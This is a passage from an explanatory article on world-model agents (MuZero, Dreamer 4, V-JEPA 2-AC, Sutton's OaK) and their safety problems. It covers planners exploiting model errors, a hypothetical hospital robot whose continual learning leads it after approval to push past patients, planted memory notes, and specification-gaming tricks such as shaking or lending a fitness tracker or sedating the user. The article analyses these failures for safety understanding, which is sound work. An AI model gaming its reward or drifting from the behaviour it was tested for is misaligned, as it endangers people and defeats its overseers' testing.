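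MuZero then runs much the same tree search as AlphaZero, but calls g wherever AlphaZero would have applied the rules. It checks which moves are legal only for the actual position, so deeper in the tree the search can try illegal moves or play on after checkmate. MuZero relies on the networks to give such moves very low probabilities, which they quickly learn to do because those moves never occur in the recorded games.

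In training, the program feeds five consecutive actions from a recorded stretch of play into g, one at a time. At each step it compares the predicted reward with the recorded one, the predicted value with how the game went, and the predicted policy with the one the search had produced. The loss is the sum of these errors and has no term that makes the hidden state resemble the board or the screen. Google DeepMind (2020) explains this choice by saying that knowing an umbrella will keep you dry is more useful than modelling the pattern of raindrops.

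The choice saves a lot of effort, but it ties the model to one reward. If people standing near a machine never affected its reward in training, the hidden state may contain no information about them. An engineer who later wanted the machine to keep away from people couldn't just add a penalty for getting too close, and would probably have to retrain the model.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. Across 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041% of a human tester's, after training on 20 billion frames per game, or more than ten years of continuous play. A second version, which reused old recordings to learn more from them, reached a median of 731% with 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days of play.

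Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested how much MuZero gained from longer searches. In Go, searches much longer than those used in training helped MuZero as much as they helped AlphaZero, which had the exact rules. In Atari, scores levelled off at about 100 passes per search and then fell slightly, presumably because the learned model was less accurate there, which limited the benefit of searching longer.

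MuZero's dynamics network predicts only one next state for each action, which suits chess but not a game with dice. A follow-up paper, *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model*, notes that deterministic models limit performance wherever chance plays a part.

### Dreamer: practising in imagination

Unlike MuZero, which searches every time it acts, Dreamer trains a policy inside its world model beforehand and then acts from the policy alone. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) set Dreamer 4, the latest version, the task of finding diamonds in the video game Minecraft without interacting with the game during training. The agent had only 2,541 hours of recorded play by hired players, including their mouse and keyboard actions. The restriction imitates robotics, where running a partly trained policy on real hardware is slow and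 can be dangerous.

Training has three phases. In the first, one network learns to compress each video frame, and another learns to predict the next compressed frame from the earlier ones and the player's actions. In the second, the policy learns to imitate what players did in each of 20 tasks, such as crafting a stone pickaxe, and a reward model learns to recognise when a task is complete.

RL comes in the third phase. The program starts from a recorded moment, the policy picks an action, the world model predicts the next frame, and the reward model scores it. Training makes an action more likely if the imagined result was better than the value function predicted, and less likely if it was worse. The size of the difference doesn't affect the update, which should limit the influence of any one overly optimistic prediction. A penalty also keeps the policy close to a frozen copy of itself from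 the imitation phase. The world model doesn't change during this phase.

Hafner and colleagues then ran the agent in the real game for 1,000 hour-long episodes, in worlds it had not encountered. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them, an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. Experienced human players need about 20 minutes to find a diamond, or about 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. People had helped the agent by writing out the order in which it should attempt the tasks, but it was still the first to find diamonds from recordings alone. A policy the researchers built from Gemma 3, a Google model pretrained on text and images, made an iron pickaxe in only 11% of episodes.

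To test the world model separately, Hafner and colleagues had a person play inside it, with the model generating every frame. The player could complete 14 of 16 tasks, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. But the model's memory covers only the last 9.6 seconds, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason. An agent training in such a world could learn to rely on things that don't happen in the real game.

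Two details of the design reduce this danger. First, the world model receives no information about which task the policy is attempting. If it did, it might learn that players who try to make a pickaxe usually end up with one, and predict success whatever the agent did. Second, the researchers trained the world model's predictions only on an unselected sample of the recordings. They used extra clips of successful play to train the policy, but not the world model, because the clips would have made its predictions too optimistic.

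### V-JEPA 2-AC: searching for a match to a picture

Dreamer 4's compressed frames have to hold enough information to reconstruct the original images. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) drops that requirement. An encoder turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises it, and a predictor learns to forecast the embedding of what comes next. The embedding can leave out details that nobody could predict, such as the position of every leaf on a tree. Training needs a safeguard against collapse, in which the encoder makes prediction trivially easy by giving every image the same embedding.

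In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder at Meta on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and predicting the embeddings of the missing parts. They then froze the encoder and trained a new action-conditioned predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, including failed attempts. Given the current embedding, the arm's pose and a possible movement, V-JEPA 2-AC predicts the embedding a quarter of a second later.

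A person sets the goal by supplying a photograph of the desired result. The encoder turns the photograph into an embedding z_g, and the cost of a plan is the distance between its predicted final embedding and that one:

J = |ẑ_H − z_g|

This is the last term of the earlier sum. To minimise it, the program draws 800 random movements and predicts the result of each. It keeps those that end closest to the goal, draws 800 more around them, and repeats this for ten rounds. The arm then makes the chosen movement and the program plans again. In the reported timing test, the program planned one step ahead and took 16 seconds per movement. A rival model that generates video took four minutes per movement, even with a tenth as many samples.

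Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, running ten trials of each task in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns to imitate demonstrations.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
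| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

The arm succeeded more often at picking up and placing a box than at grasping one, although placing a box requires grasping it. The success rates must therefore depend partly on how the researchers set up each task and, with 20 trials per task, partly on luck. For pick-and-place, people supplied two intermediate photographs as well as the final one, and the program switched between them on a fixed schedule of 4, 10 and 4 steps. Without the intermediate photographs, a planner that looks one step ahead would have no reason to fetch the object first.

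The researchers also tried camera positions by hand until they found one that worked. The camera often couldn't see the robot's base, so the model had to infer which way "left" was. In one test, the model rated a movement of about 5 centimetres as best when the correct movement was 10 centimetres in the same direction. Planning again can correct this error.

*Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (2026) built on V-JEPA 2-AC and kept the encoder, but trained a new predictor because the cameras, scenes and actions in its simulated tests were different. Knowledge of what things look like seems to carry over to a new setting more easily than knowledge of what an action will do.

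### LeCun's 2022 architecture and AMI Labs

V-JEPA 2-AC implements part of a six-module design that LeCun proposed in 2022 in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. That design is the closest thing to a public blueprint for AMI Labs.

| Module | Job in the 2022 design | Counterpart in V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Estimates the current state of the world | Video encoder |
| World model | Predicts what possible actions would lead to | Predictor |
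| Cost | Scores predicted states, partly by built-in rules and partly by a learned forecast of later costs | Distance to the goal photograph |
| Actor | Proposes actions and searches for the cheapest sequence | Repeated random sampling |
| Memory | Stores states and their costs | Nothing beyond recent frames |
| Configurator | Adjusts the other modules to the task at hand | People who choose the photographs and the schedule |

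The configurator would have to break a task such as making coffee into steps and give the cost module a goal for each. LeCun's paper leaves open how the configurator would learn to do this. People did this job in the robot experiments, so the experiments provide no evidence that a machine can do it.

While still at Meta, LeCun summarised the programme in a Paris talk that Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes. He said the systems should learn world models from sensory input, remember, reason, plan towards an objective, and be controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". AMI's name also comes from Meta, where researchers already called their goal Advanced Machine Intelligence.

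The safety claim depends on the cost module, because engineers can write at least part of a planner's objective themselves. This is an advantage, but the module evaluates only predicted states. If the world model fails to predict that a robot arm will hit somebody, the plan's total cost won't include the injury, however high a cost the engineers have set for it.

AMI Labs describes the same programme on its website, with models that predict in an abstract space and agents that use them to plan actions "subject to safety guardrails". It names industrial process control, robotics, wearable devices and healthcare as applications, and promises open publications and open-source software. ClawBeat reports that AMI and its partners have also explored manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors.

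AMI's co-founder Pascale Fung described two kinds of agent in a lecture at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2026, according to 雷峰网's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺*. One works through smart glasses and plans the steps of a task for the wearer to carry out, such as buying a ticket from an unfamiliar machine in the Paris metro. The other controls a robot or a vehicle and breaks an instruction like "clean my room" into subtasks, and those into motor movements. The glasses are perhaps the safer product, because the wearer can ignore a bad plan.

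The article credits Fung and LeCun's team with V-JEPA 2 and a newer model, LeWorldModel. V-JEPA 2 came from Meta. LeCun co-wrote the LeWorldModel paper, but its listed affiliations are universities, the Mila institute and Samsung. So people at AMI have published forerunners of its design, but the company has not yet shown a system of its own that combines the six modules.

*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) removes some practical obstacles. It trains the encoder and the predictor together, and prevents collapse with one extra term in the loss that spreads the embeddings out. The model has 15 million parameters and trains on one graphics chip in a few hours. It plans in under a second, up to 48 times faster than a comparable system with a large pretrained encoder. The tests were simulated tasks, such as pushing a block into place, and the authors say planning "remains restricted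 to short horizons".

*Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026), which describes a related design, also reports that planning with its model is slow and that someone still has to supply a goal each time.

### Small errors over many steps

Fung argued at ICML that LLMs are unsuited to robots because they hallucinate. False information may do little harm in a chat, but a robot that acts on it can cause a collision. World models also make false predictions, which carry the same risk. Two simple calculations show how such errors affect a plan.

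Suppose a learned model predicts each step correctly with probability 0.98, independently of the other steps. The probability that it predicts every step of an n-step plan correctly is then 0.98ⁿ, which is about 90% for 5 steps, 82% for 10 and 36% for 50.

In practice, errors depend on one another because each prediction is the input for the next. One mistake can take the model into situations unlike its training data, where further mistakes are more likely. Assran and colleagues confirm that V-JEPA 2-AC's predictions get worse as the sequence gets longer. Some errors are harmless, though. If the model misplaces a cup by a millimetre, the plan may still work.

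Training the model to predict from its own output can reduce the problem. MuZero's loss covers five consecutive predicted steps, and V-JEPA 2-AC's includes sequences of two. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) derives bounds that relate a model's prediction error in training to how far its plans fall short of the best available, for one step and for many. Bounds like these usually assume that the agent meets situations similar to its training data, so they give little assurance about unusual ones.

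### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

Model exploitation can happen even over a single step. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans that are all truly worth 0, and the model's estimate for each is off by a random amount, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The estimates are right on average, but the planner picks the plan with the highest estimate, which averages about 3.2 even though the plan is worth 0.

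Comparing more plans makes this worse. The best of 10 plans appears to be worth about 1.5, the best of 100 about 2.5 and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. The errors can also cause the planner to miss a good plan. If one plan among the 1,000 is truly worth 2, the planner will choose it only about one time in eight, because some worthless plan usually has a higher estimate.

These figures assume that the errors are independent. Similar plans tend to have similar errors, so 1,000 of them may behave more like 50 independent ones, which makes the disappointment smaller. But errors also tend to be larger for actions that are rare in the training data, and a search for high estimates tends to favour those actions, which makes the disappointment larger. Assran and colleagues limited each movement of their robot arm to about 13 centimetres because larger movements were uncommon in the recordings.

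A policy trained in imagination has the same problem, even without any search at run time. Over many imagined games, RL strengthens whatever behavior the world model predicts will earn high reward, even when the prediction is wrong. In all these cases, the cost or reward can be exactly what the designers wanted. The fault is in the model's predictions, so checking the objective more carefully won't reveal it.

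The fault shows up afterwards, when the predicted and real results differ. Maes and colleagues measured this difference in LeWorldModel as "surprise". It rose sharply when an object jumped to another place, and much less when an object changed colour. An agent could stop and call for help when this measure is high, though by then it has already taken the action.

### Remedies and what they cost

Planning again after each action limits how long the agent follows a false prediction. This works well when mistakes are small and reversible, as with the arm that moved half the required distance, but it can't undo damage such as a broken glass. Because the new plan comes from the same model, an error that made a bad action look attractive once may do so again. Replanning also takes time. At 16 seconds per movement, the 18 steps of a pick-and-place task need almost five minutes of computing.

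A short planning window avoids the least reliable predictions, but the agent may miss plans that make things worse before they make them better, as with the heater that never switched on. People can add intermediate goals, and a value function can estimate what lies beyond the window. But a learned value function also makes errors, which the planner can exploit in the same way.

Hierarchical planning, where one level sets subgoals and another plans the movements, might allow longer plans with fewer predictions at each level. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026), a paper on self-driving cars, lists this among recent proposals, along with training embeddings to follow straighter paths and updating the world model while the agent plans. Updating the model during planning could correct errors quickly, but the agent would then be using a model that engineers had not tested.

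An ensemble is a set of separately trained world models whose predictions the planner averages. In the example, using five models with independent errors reduces the standard deviation of the error from 1 to about 0.45, and the highest predicted value among 1,000 worthless plans from 3.2 to about 1.4. Training and each prediction take roughly five times as much computing. The improvement is smaller in practice, because models trained on the same recordings tend to make the same errors. If the recordings include no wet floors, all five models may wrongly predict that the robot can cross one.

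The planner can also use the disagreement between the models as a warning. It scores each plan by

average predicted value − κ × disagreement

where κ (kappa) sets how cautious the agent is. Suppose plan A has an average of 3 and a disagreement of 2, and plan B has an average of 2 and a disagreement of 0.5. With κ = 0 the planner chooses A. With κ = 1 the scores are 1 and 1.5, so it chooses B. Dreamer 4's penalty for straying from recorded play has a similar effect, and so does the limit on the arm's movements, although neither measures uncertainty directly.

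Such penalties make an agent prefer familiar options, even when an unfamiliar one would have been better. This suits a hospital robot but not a company that hopes for discoveries like AlphaGo's move 37. A high κ would rule out many bad surprises and probably most of the good ones too. The designer has to choose κ without knowing how the harm avoided compares with the benefit lost.

For AMI's kind of design, the method is also at an early stage. A standard JEPA predicts one embedding, with no estimate of its uncertainty. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, describes a variant that represents several possible futures, but researchers have so far studied it only in theory and in toy experiments. Engineers could instead train an ensemble of JEPAs, but that would multiply the compute needed, and planning with a single large JEPA is already slow.

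## Agents that keep learning after release

Dreamer 4's policy was fixed by the time it played Minecraft, as was V-JEPA 2-AC's world model by the time it moved a robot arm. Oak Lab wants its agents to keep learning instead. According to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton*, Sutton predicts that agents able to learn on the job won't need a special training phase. Testers would then have no finished version to approve, which makes this the hardest of the new designs to fit into existing safety practice.

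### Why learning should never stop

Sutton and Javed believe that no agent can capture the whole world, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations. They call this the big world hypothesis. One reason is that the world contains other agents. Javed told Sequoia that the world's two largest AI systems could not model each other because they would be equally complex.

Javed illustrates the ability they want with people who lose proprioception, the sense of how one's own body is positioned. These people can't walk at first, but over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet. Their brains replace an assumption that had been true for decades. A robot with worn motors has a milder version of the same problem.

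*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothesis a mathematical form. It treats the agent as a small program running inside a larger computation, its world, which always has more capacity than the agent, however large the agent grows. In this setting, any agent that stops learning does worse than it could have done. But the result depends on the objective. The experiments score an agent by how much continued learning reduces its prediction errors compared with a copy that has stopped learning, so a frozen agent can hardly score well. This score doesn't show how much a delivery robot or a cooling controller would lose by freezing, which probably differs a lot from job to job.

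Oak Lab's target of a trillion parameters on 20 watts fits this view, since an agent that learns wherever it is can't depend on a data centre. Javed says that merely storing a trillion parameters in today's memory would probably take more than 20 watts. Sutton estimates that efficiency doubles every 18 months, or improves about 100-fold in ten years, so the target is plausible in ten years if 2,000 watts would be enough today. To save energy, the company's methods learn from each experience as it arrives and, The Next Web reports, don't store or replay the data. This makes oversight harder, because a company that keeps no record of what an agent experienced will struggle to find out why the agent changed.

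### The OaK architecture

OaK stands for "options and knowledge". An option is a way of behaving and a rule for when to stop, such as "drive to the lift and stop at the doors". The knowledge is a world model that predicts where each option leads. In the abstract of the talk *The OaK Architecture* (Amii, 2025), Sutton lists three special features: all the components learn continually, each weight in the network has its own learned step size, and the agent keeps creating new abstractions.

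The step size sets how far a weight moves in response to an error. If two weights each need a correction of 2, and their step sizes are 0.1 and 0.0001, the first moves by 0.2 and the second by 0.0002. Sutton wants most weights to have tiny step sizes, so that a new experience changes only the parts of the network relevant to it.

Degris, Javed and colleagues (2024), in *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning*, tested IDBD, a method Sutton published in 1992 that Oak Lab's NetworkIDBD is descended from. IDBD raises a weight's step size when successive corrections point the same way and lowers it when they cancel out. On simple problems it consistently improved the step sizes, while the widely used methods RMSProp and Adam did not, and could move them away from better values. Javed says that a network has to learn from scratch with such algorithms, because it learns how to learn at the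 same time as it learns everything else, so they can't simply be switched on in an existing model.

The agent creates its abstractions in five steps. A hospital delivery robot might go through them like this:

1. It constructs a feature, here an internal signal that is high when a lift door is open.
2. It sets itself a subtask, which is to make that signal high.
3. It learns an option that solves the subtask, by calling the lift and waiting in front of it.
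4. It learns a model of the option, which predicts that this takes about 40 seconds and ends at an open lift.
5. It plans with the model, so that a trip to the fourth floor becomes a few large steps instead of thousands of wheel movements.

When features turn out to help with planning, the agent builds more abstract features from them. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has lost its way by ignoring* describes this as a self-reinforcing loop limited only by computing power. Sutton compares it to a baby who goes from toy to toy, finding out what each one can do.

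Nobody has built the whole loop at scale. In a lecture at MIT in May 2026, Sutton named reliable continual learning and the generation of new features from existing ones as unsolved problems, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). "We don't have it yet", he said of continual learning, and gave this as the main reason he had no large-scale examples to show. *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) demonstrated the later steps on a small scale, in gridworlds where an agent moves from square to square through a few rooms. The researchers ran the steps one after another, whereas OaK needs them to run together, and the paper says that the methods for deciding what to plan about are "yet to be invented".

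The small scale is partly deliberate. Amii's *The Alberta Plan is a roadmap to a ‘grand scientific prize’* explains that Sutton regards the 12-step research plan behind OaK as a retreat that isolates each problem in its simplest setting. Continual deep learning is the second step.

### Networks that stop being able to learn

Step two is difficult because ordinary networks gradually become worse at learning. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, with Sutton as last author, demonstrated this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024) using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They gave a network one pair of categories after another, such as cats and houses, then stop signs and school buses. For each pair, the network trained on 1,200 images and was tested on 200 others. The pairs didn't get harder, so falling scores would mean that the network was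 losing its ability to learn. It got up to 88% correct on early pairs, but by the 2,000th pair it did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which has no hidden layers.

In another test, a network learned to recognise five categories of object, then ten, and so on up to 100. At first its earlier training helped it do better than a network trained from scratch on the same categories. After 40 categories the earlier training made it do worse, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower than that of the network trained from scratch.

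The result most relevant to agents comes from a simulated robot ant that learned to walk by RL. The researchers used PPO, a standard algorithm that developers also use to train LLMs on human feedback. The ant's performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, even though nothing in its environment changed. After 20 million steps, it failed in every episode. At 30 steps a second, 3 million steps take about 28 hours, so a one-day acceptance test would have ended before the collapse, with performance near its peak.

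In the failing networks, many units had gone dormant, meaning they almost never produced output, and many of the others had become similar to each other. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) cites several competing explanations for the loss of plasticity, so the cause is still unsettled.

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, trains the network in the usual way but also replaces a few of its least useful units with fresh random ones. It tracks the usefulness u of each unit with a running average:

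u ← 0.99 × u + 0.01 × |h| × (sum of |w|)

where h is the unit's output and the w are the weights on its outgoing connections. When the program replaces a unit, it gives the new one random incoming weights and sets the outgoing weights to zero, so the newcomer has no effect until training finds a use for it. Replacement is slow. In a layer of 512 units, the program replaced about one unit every 200 updates.

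Random replacement eliminated the handicap in the 100-category test and gave the best results on the sequence of image pairs. Together with a small penalty on large weights, it kept the ant improving throughout 50 million steps. The penalty alone also prevented much of the loss in several experiments.

The formula suggests a risk for agents that must handle rare emergencies. A unit that responds only to a fire alarm contributes nothing on ordinary days. After 1,000 steps without an alarm, its calculated usefulness has fallen to about 0.004% of its earlier value, which puts it among the first candidates for replacement. If it were replaced, the robot would behave exactly as before until the next alarm. None of these experiments included rare emergencies, so the size of this risk is unknown. A designer could reduce it by protecting chosen units or having the agent rehearse emergencies regularly.

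Catastrophic forgetting, in which a network learns new things but loses old ones, is a different failure from loss of plasticity, in which it can't learn new things properly. Dohare and colleagues kept training on the old categories in the 100-category test so that forgetting wouldn't confuse the result, so their success there doesn't show that they have also solved forgetting. Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable" with learned step sizes and fresh units, but the published evidence for the step sizes comes mostly from simple problems. Lewandowski and colleagues, who work in the same Alberta community, found that deep nonlinear networks (the usual kind) still struggled to keep adapting in their test.

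### Keen's robot at the joystick

Carmack, who employed Sutton and Javed until July, is less confident. *UpperBound 25 talk notes* says that an agent that masters one Atari game, spends a long time on others and then returns to the first starts out playing almost at random. It relearns the game faster than the first time, but Carmack calls the forgetting "unacceptable", since people keep much of a skill for years without practice. Carmack's explanation, which also matters for safety, is that updating anything in a conventional network changes everything else at least slightly, and billions of tiny changes become destructive even if each is random.

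Carmack also doubts that an agent can learn many different tasks over several days without a store of past experience to replay. Amii's *Rupam Mahmood, Streaming Deep RL, Upper Bound 2025* (2025) reports a breakthrough that lets an agent learn stably while using each experience only once. Oak Lab's goal requires stable learning, but the agent would also have to remember its old skills.

Keen tests RL outside the simulator. *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up with the camera and the motorised joystick, in which the game keeps running instead of waiting for the agent to move, as it does in most benchmarks. The delay from screen to joystick is about 165 milliseconds, similar to a person's reaction time, not counting the time the network needs to choose an action. Carmack's notes say that many recent high-performance algorithms perform very poorly when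 their actions take effect late. Keen's agent, which does replay stored experience, learned all six games that the team tried. The experiments ran for nearly 145 hours without anyone having to intervene.

The team then moved policies trained for six hours to a second robot of the same design. The policies did worse in all six games. In Pong, the paddle moved in the right direction but kept narrowly missing the ball. The team let the agent keep learning on the new robot in two of the games, and it improved.

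This is the best evidence for continual learning from any of these companies' own systems. It also counts against relying on a single test, because two robots running the same network performed differently before either had learned anything new. One part of Keen's design doesn't learn. If a motor draws too much current, a fixed program stops it and briefly cuts its power. Javed and colleagues call this a reflex, and training can't remove it.

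### A month after approval

Suppose a hospital is testing a delivery robot that will keep learning after it is approved. When somebody is standing in the corridor, the robot can wait, or it can push on slowly and rely on the person to move. It keeps an estimate of what each choice is worth. Waiting is worth 10 points, after a small deduction for the late delivery. Pushing on averaged 6 points in the tests, because people stood their ground and the robot had to reverse. The robot therefore waits, and the testers approve it.

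On the ward, busy nurses step aside, and pushing on earns 12 points. The robot tries this once a day, because an agent that never tries alternatives can't discover that they have improved. After each try it moves its estimate 5% of the way towards the result:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.05 × (12 − old estimate)

| Day | Estimate for pushing on | Estimate for waiting | Usual behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
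| 0 | 6.00 | 10 | Waits |
| 7 | 7.81 | 10 | Waits |
| 14 | 9.07 | 10 | Waits |
| 21 | 9.96 | 10 | Waits |
| 22 | 10.06 | 10 | Pushes on |
| 30 | About 12 | 10 | Pushes on |

An observer would notice almost nothing for the first three weeks. From day 22 the robot keeps moving at nearly every encounter, and the results quickly confirm its new estimate. On day 30 it meets a patient with a walking frame who can't step aside. Nobody has tampered with the robot or changed its reward, and every update followed correctly from what had happened, but the robot was approved when its estimates were different.

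A second copy, approved on the same day, works on a ward where most people in the corridor are frail and don't move, so it keeps waiting. Investigators who examined this copy after the accident would find nothing wrong with it. Sutton and Javed expect and welcome this kind of divergence because the world is too big for one copy to learn alone, and copies with different experiences can learn different things.

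Someone could also deliberately teach the robot to push on by stepping aside every time it tried. Javed wants people to be able to teach their own version of a model without having to "fight with 100,000 other people" over what it learns. Pooling data from many users, as Cursor does, is inefficient for learning one person's wishes, but it dilutes the influence of any one malicious user. An agent that learns from a single stream of experience lacks this protection, and whoever spends the most time with it has the most influence.

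The OaK robot would also be pursuing subtasks that nobody wrote. It might find a feature that is high when a corridor is empty, and learn an option that clears corridors. *Reward-Respecting Subtasks* proposes a partial safeguard. Many earlier methods trained an option to reach its subgoal while ignoring the main reward. Here the option earns

the main reward collected along the way + a bonus for the feature when the option ends

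so any penalty in the main reward still counts. If frightening a patient costs 20 points and the bonus for an empty corridor is 5, the option has no reason to frighten anyone. The paper proposed this because it produces options that are more useful for planning, but it would help with safety too. It can't help with harms that the main reward leaves out, and the bonus may outweigh small penalties. Testers would also face a list of subtasks that keeps growing, made from features that have no names.

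### What it costs to hold an agent still

Sutton is aware that a mind that keeps changing might go wrong. In the Sequoia interview, he says that an LLM's knowledge stays correct because people check it during post-training and then freeze it. Oak Lab's biggest ambition is to build a mind that can keep its own knowledge coherent rather than "drifting off into crazy land". Coherence would be valuable, but it isn't the same as safety. The robot that pushes past patients is unsafe even though its beliefs about nurses are coherent.

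The simplest solution is to release frozen copies, which no longer learn. The hospital robot would wait for people on day 30 as it did on day 0. But it would also never adapt to a worn wheel, and Keen's results suggest that even slight physical differences can matter. A compromise is to let a separate copy learn from the frozen robot's experience, and release that copy if it passes testing. AlphaGo Zero's training did something similar, promoting a new network only after it had won a match. However, the learning copy would never see the results of its own choices, and Carmack warns that RL without this feedback can drift into "a coherent fantasy untested by reality". The copy would therefore need somewhere to practise under supervision between releases.

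Limiting the size of each update gives up less, but it mostly delays the change in behaviour. If the robot moved its estimate by 1% per try instead of 5%, it would start pushing on after 110 days instead of 22. PPO already discourages large changes to the policy in any one update, and the ant collapsed anyway. A limit on the total distance from the approved version is stronger, like the penalty that kept Dreamer 4's policy close to a frozen copy, but it also limits what the agent can learn. Engineers would have to measure that distance in behaviour, because the robot's estimate rose by only 0.1 points on the day its behaviour changed.

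An agent that learns its own step sizes can change even how fast it learns after it has been approved. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of continual learning, argues that researchers should treat the tuning of an algorithm's settings as part of deployment instead of hiding it in an earlier phase. This is sensible for honest experiments, but tuning during deployment means that the settings covered by a safety test may have changed a month after approval.

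Rollback restores an earlier saved version of the agent. Keen's system saves the weights and the state of the learning algorithm, so its experiments can resume exactly where they left off. For an agent with a trillion parameters, one copy of the weights, at two bytes each, would take up two terabytes. A hospital could afford that much storage, but it would be awkward to fit in a machine running on 20 watts. Restoring the robot to day 0 would also erase everything useful it had learned since. Unless somebody changed the reward or the robot's surroundings, it would be pushing on again 22 days later, because the nurses would still step aside.

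Periodic retesting leaves the agent free to learn between tests, so its behaviour can change soon after a test. A test on day 21 would show the robot waiting, but its behaviour would change the next day. Testers could get earlier warning by also checking the robot's estimates, since the gap between the two choices had been closing for three weeks. That works with two numbers that have a known meaning, but it would be much harder with the features an OaK agent invents. Every copy would also need its own tests, each with enough trials to detect rare failures.

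A hospital could combine these measures and release a tested update every month with little loss, because its corridors change slowly. This would suit Oak Lab much less, because an agent that has to adjust within minutes to a new body or a slippery floor can't wait for the next release, and one that learns a particular person's wishes needs its own updates. It might be better to let the robot quickly learn how to move, but test any change to choices such as whether to push past people before it takes effect. OaK makes this separation difficult because all its parts learn and it builds high-level choices out of low-level ones.

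### How LLM products change

Most LLM products change when the developer releases a new version. The developer trains the new version, tests it and then freezes the weights, so many people use the same tested network. Cursor updates its autocomplete model more often, but the company can still test each update before releasing it.

Memory makes LLM assistants more like agents that keep learning. Many assistants now save notes about a user and add them to later conversations, so the same weights can produce different behaviour after months of use. Somebody could plant a harmful note, just as somebody could train the hospital robot to push on. But people can usually read the notes and delete them, which restores the model that the developer tested. An OaK agent would spread a lesson over many weights, so people couldn't read it or easily remove it without affecting other lessons. Developers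 of LLM products could already measure how memory affects safety by running their safety tests on a model with a year of realistic notes and again with none.

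## How a reward is specified and exploited

The delivery robot learned to push past patients because its reward did not penalise making people step aside. An LLM trained further on the same faulty reward would probably have behaved better, at least at first, because it would already have learned from a great deal of text in which people wait for somebody with a walking frame. An agent that starts from random settings has no such habits, so it is likely to ignore whatever its reward leaves out.

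In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who works on RL agents, shows how much depends on the reward function, a small piece of code. An agent like AlphaZero that gets +1 for winning a board game and −1 for losing becomes very good at winning. If somebody swaps the two numbers, the same program becomes very good at losing, which is hard when the opponent is also trying to lose. Byrnes adds that a 300-page RL textbook will probably have a few paragraphs on choosing the reward, with the rest about maximising it.

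The reward for a board game can be specified in at most a few paragraphs, because everyone agrees on who has won, but a reward for "improve my fitness" is much harder to write.

### A reward that adjusts to its user

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton note that an agent could optimise a single measurement, such as cost, exam results, heart rate or energy use, but then people couldn't steer it towards whatever they wanted. They suggest putting a neural network between such measurements and the agent. The network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and returns a single number, the reward. That number might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps for a user who wants to get fitter, or on a Spanish exam result for one who wants to learn Spanish.

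Users also report how satisfied they are, and training adjusts how the reward network selects and combines the measurements to increase that satisfaction. The agent, meanwhile, changes its behaviour to increase the reward. A little human feedback could direct a lot of learning this way, since a fitness tracker produces readings all day and the user might rate their satisfaction only once a week. Silver and Sutton call this a sketch and say that other approaches may also work.

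Silver made a bolder claim for the idea on DeepMind's podcast, using the thought experiment in which a machine told to make paperclips covers the world with them. Silver argued that a machine with the overall goal of supporting human well-being, and an understanding of people's distress signals, would change course "the moment it starts to create too many paperclips" and upset people (transcribed in Byrnes, 2025, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*). Silver also said that an enormous amount of research remained and did not claim to have the answers.

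The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* reports two more of Silver and Sutton's safety arguments: agents that act in the real world could learn to recognise unintended consequences, and slow processes such as medical studies would hold back reckless progress. The second argument holds for drug trials, but an agent that trades shares or writes software can try thousands of things in an hour.

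### What a fitness tracker measures

Suppose the reward network has settled on this formula for the user who wants to get fit:

reward = steps / 10,000 + hours slept / 8

If the user walks 9,000 steps and sleeps 7 hours, the agent receives a reward of 0.9 + 0.875 = 1.775. If the agent instead gets somebody to strap the tracker to a shaking machine that logs 60,000 steps, it receives 6 + 0.875 = 6.875, even if the user doesn't walk at all. This example is adapted from Byrnes, who uses a paint shaker.

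This is specification gaming, which means earning high reward in a way the designer did not want. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, for example, a real agent scored points by spinning in circles instead of following the course. Designers usually respond by changing the reward and training again. The table shows what could happen if the designer of the fitness agent did this four times.

| Reward | Honest day | Gamed day | The trick |
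|---|---|---|---|
| Original formula | 1.775 | 6.875 | Shake the tracker |
| Each part capped at 1 | 1.775 | 1.875 | Shake the tracker |
| Steps count a tenth as much | 0.965 | 1.475 | Shake the tracker |
| Sleep only | 0.875 | 1.750 | Sedate the user for 14 hours |
| Steps count only with a raised heart rate | 1.775 | 4.875 | Lend the tracker to a runner who does 40,000 steps |

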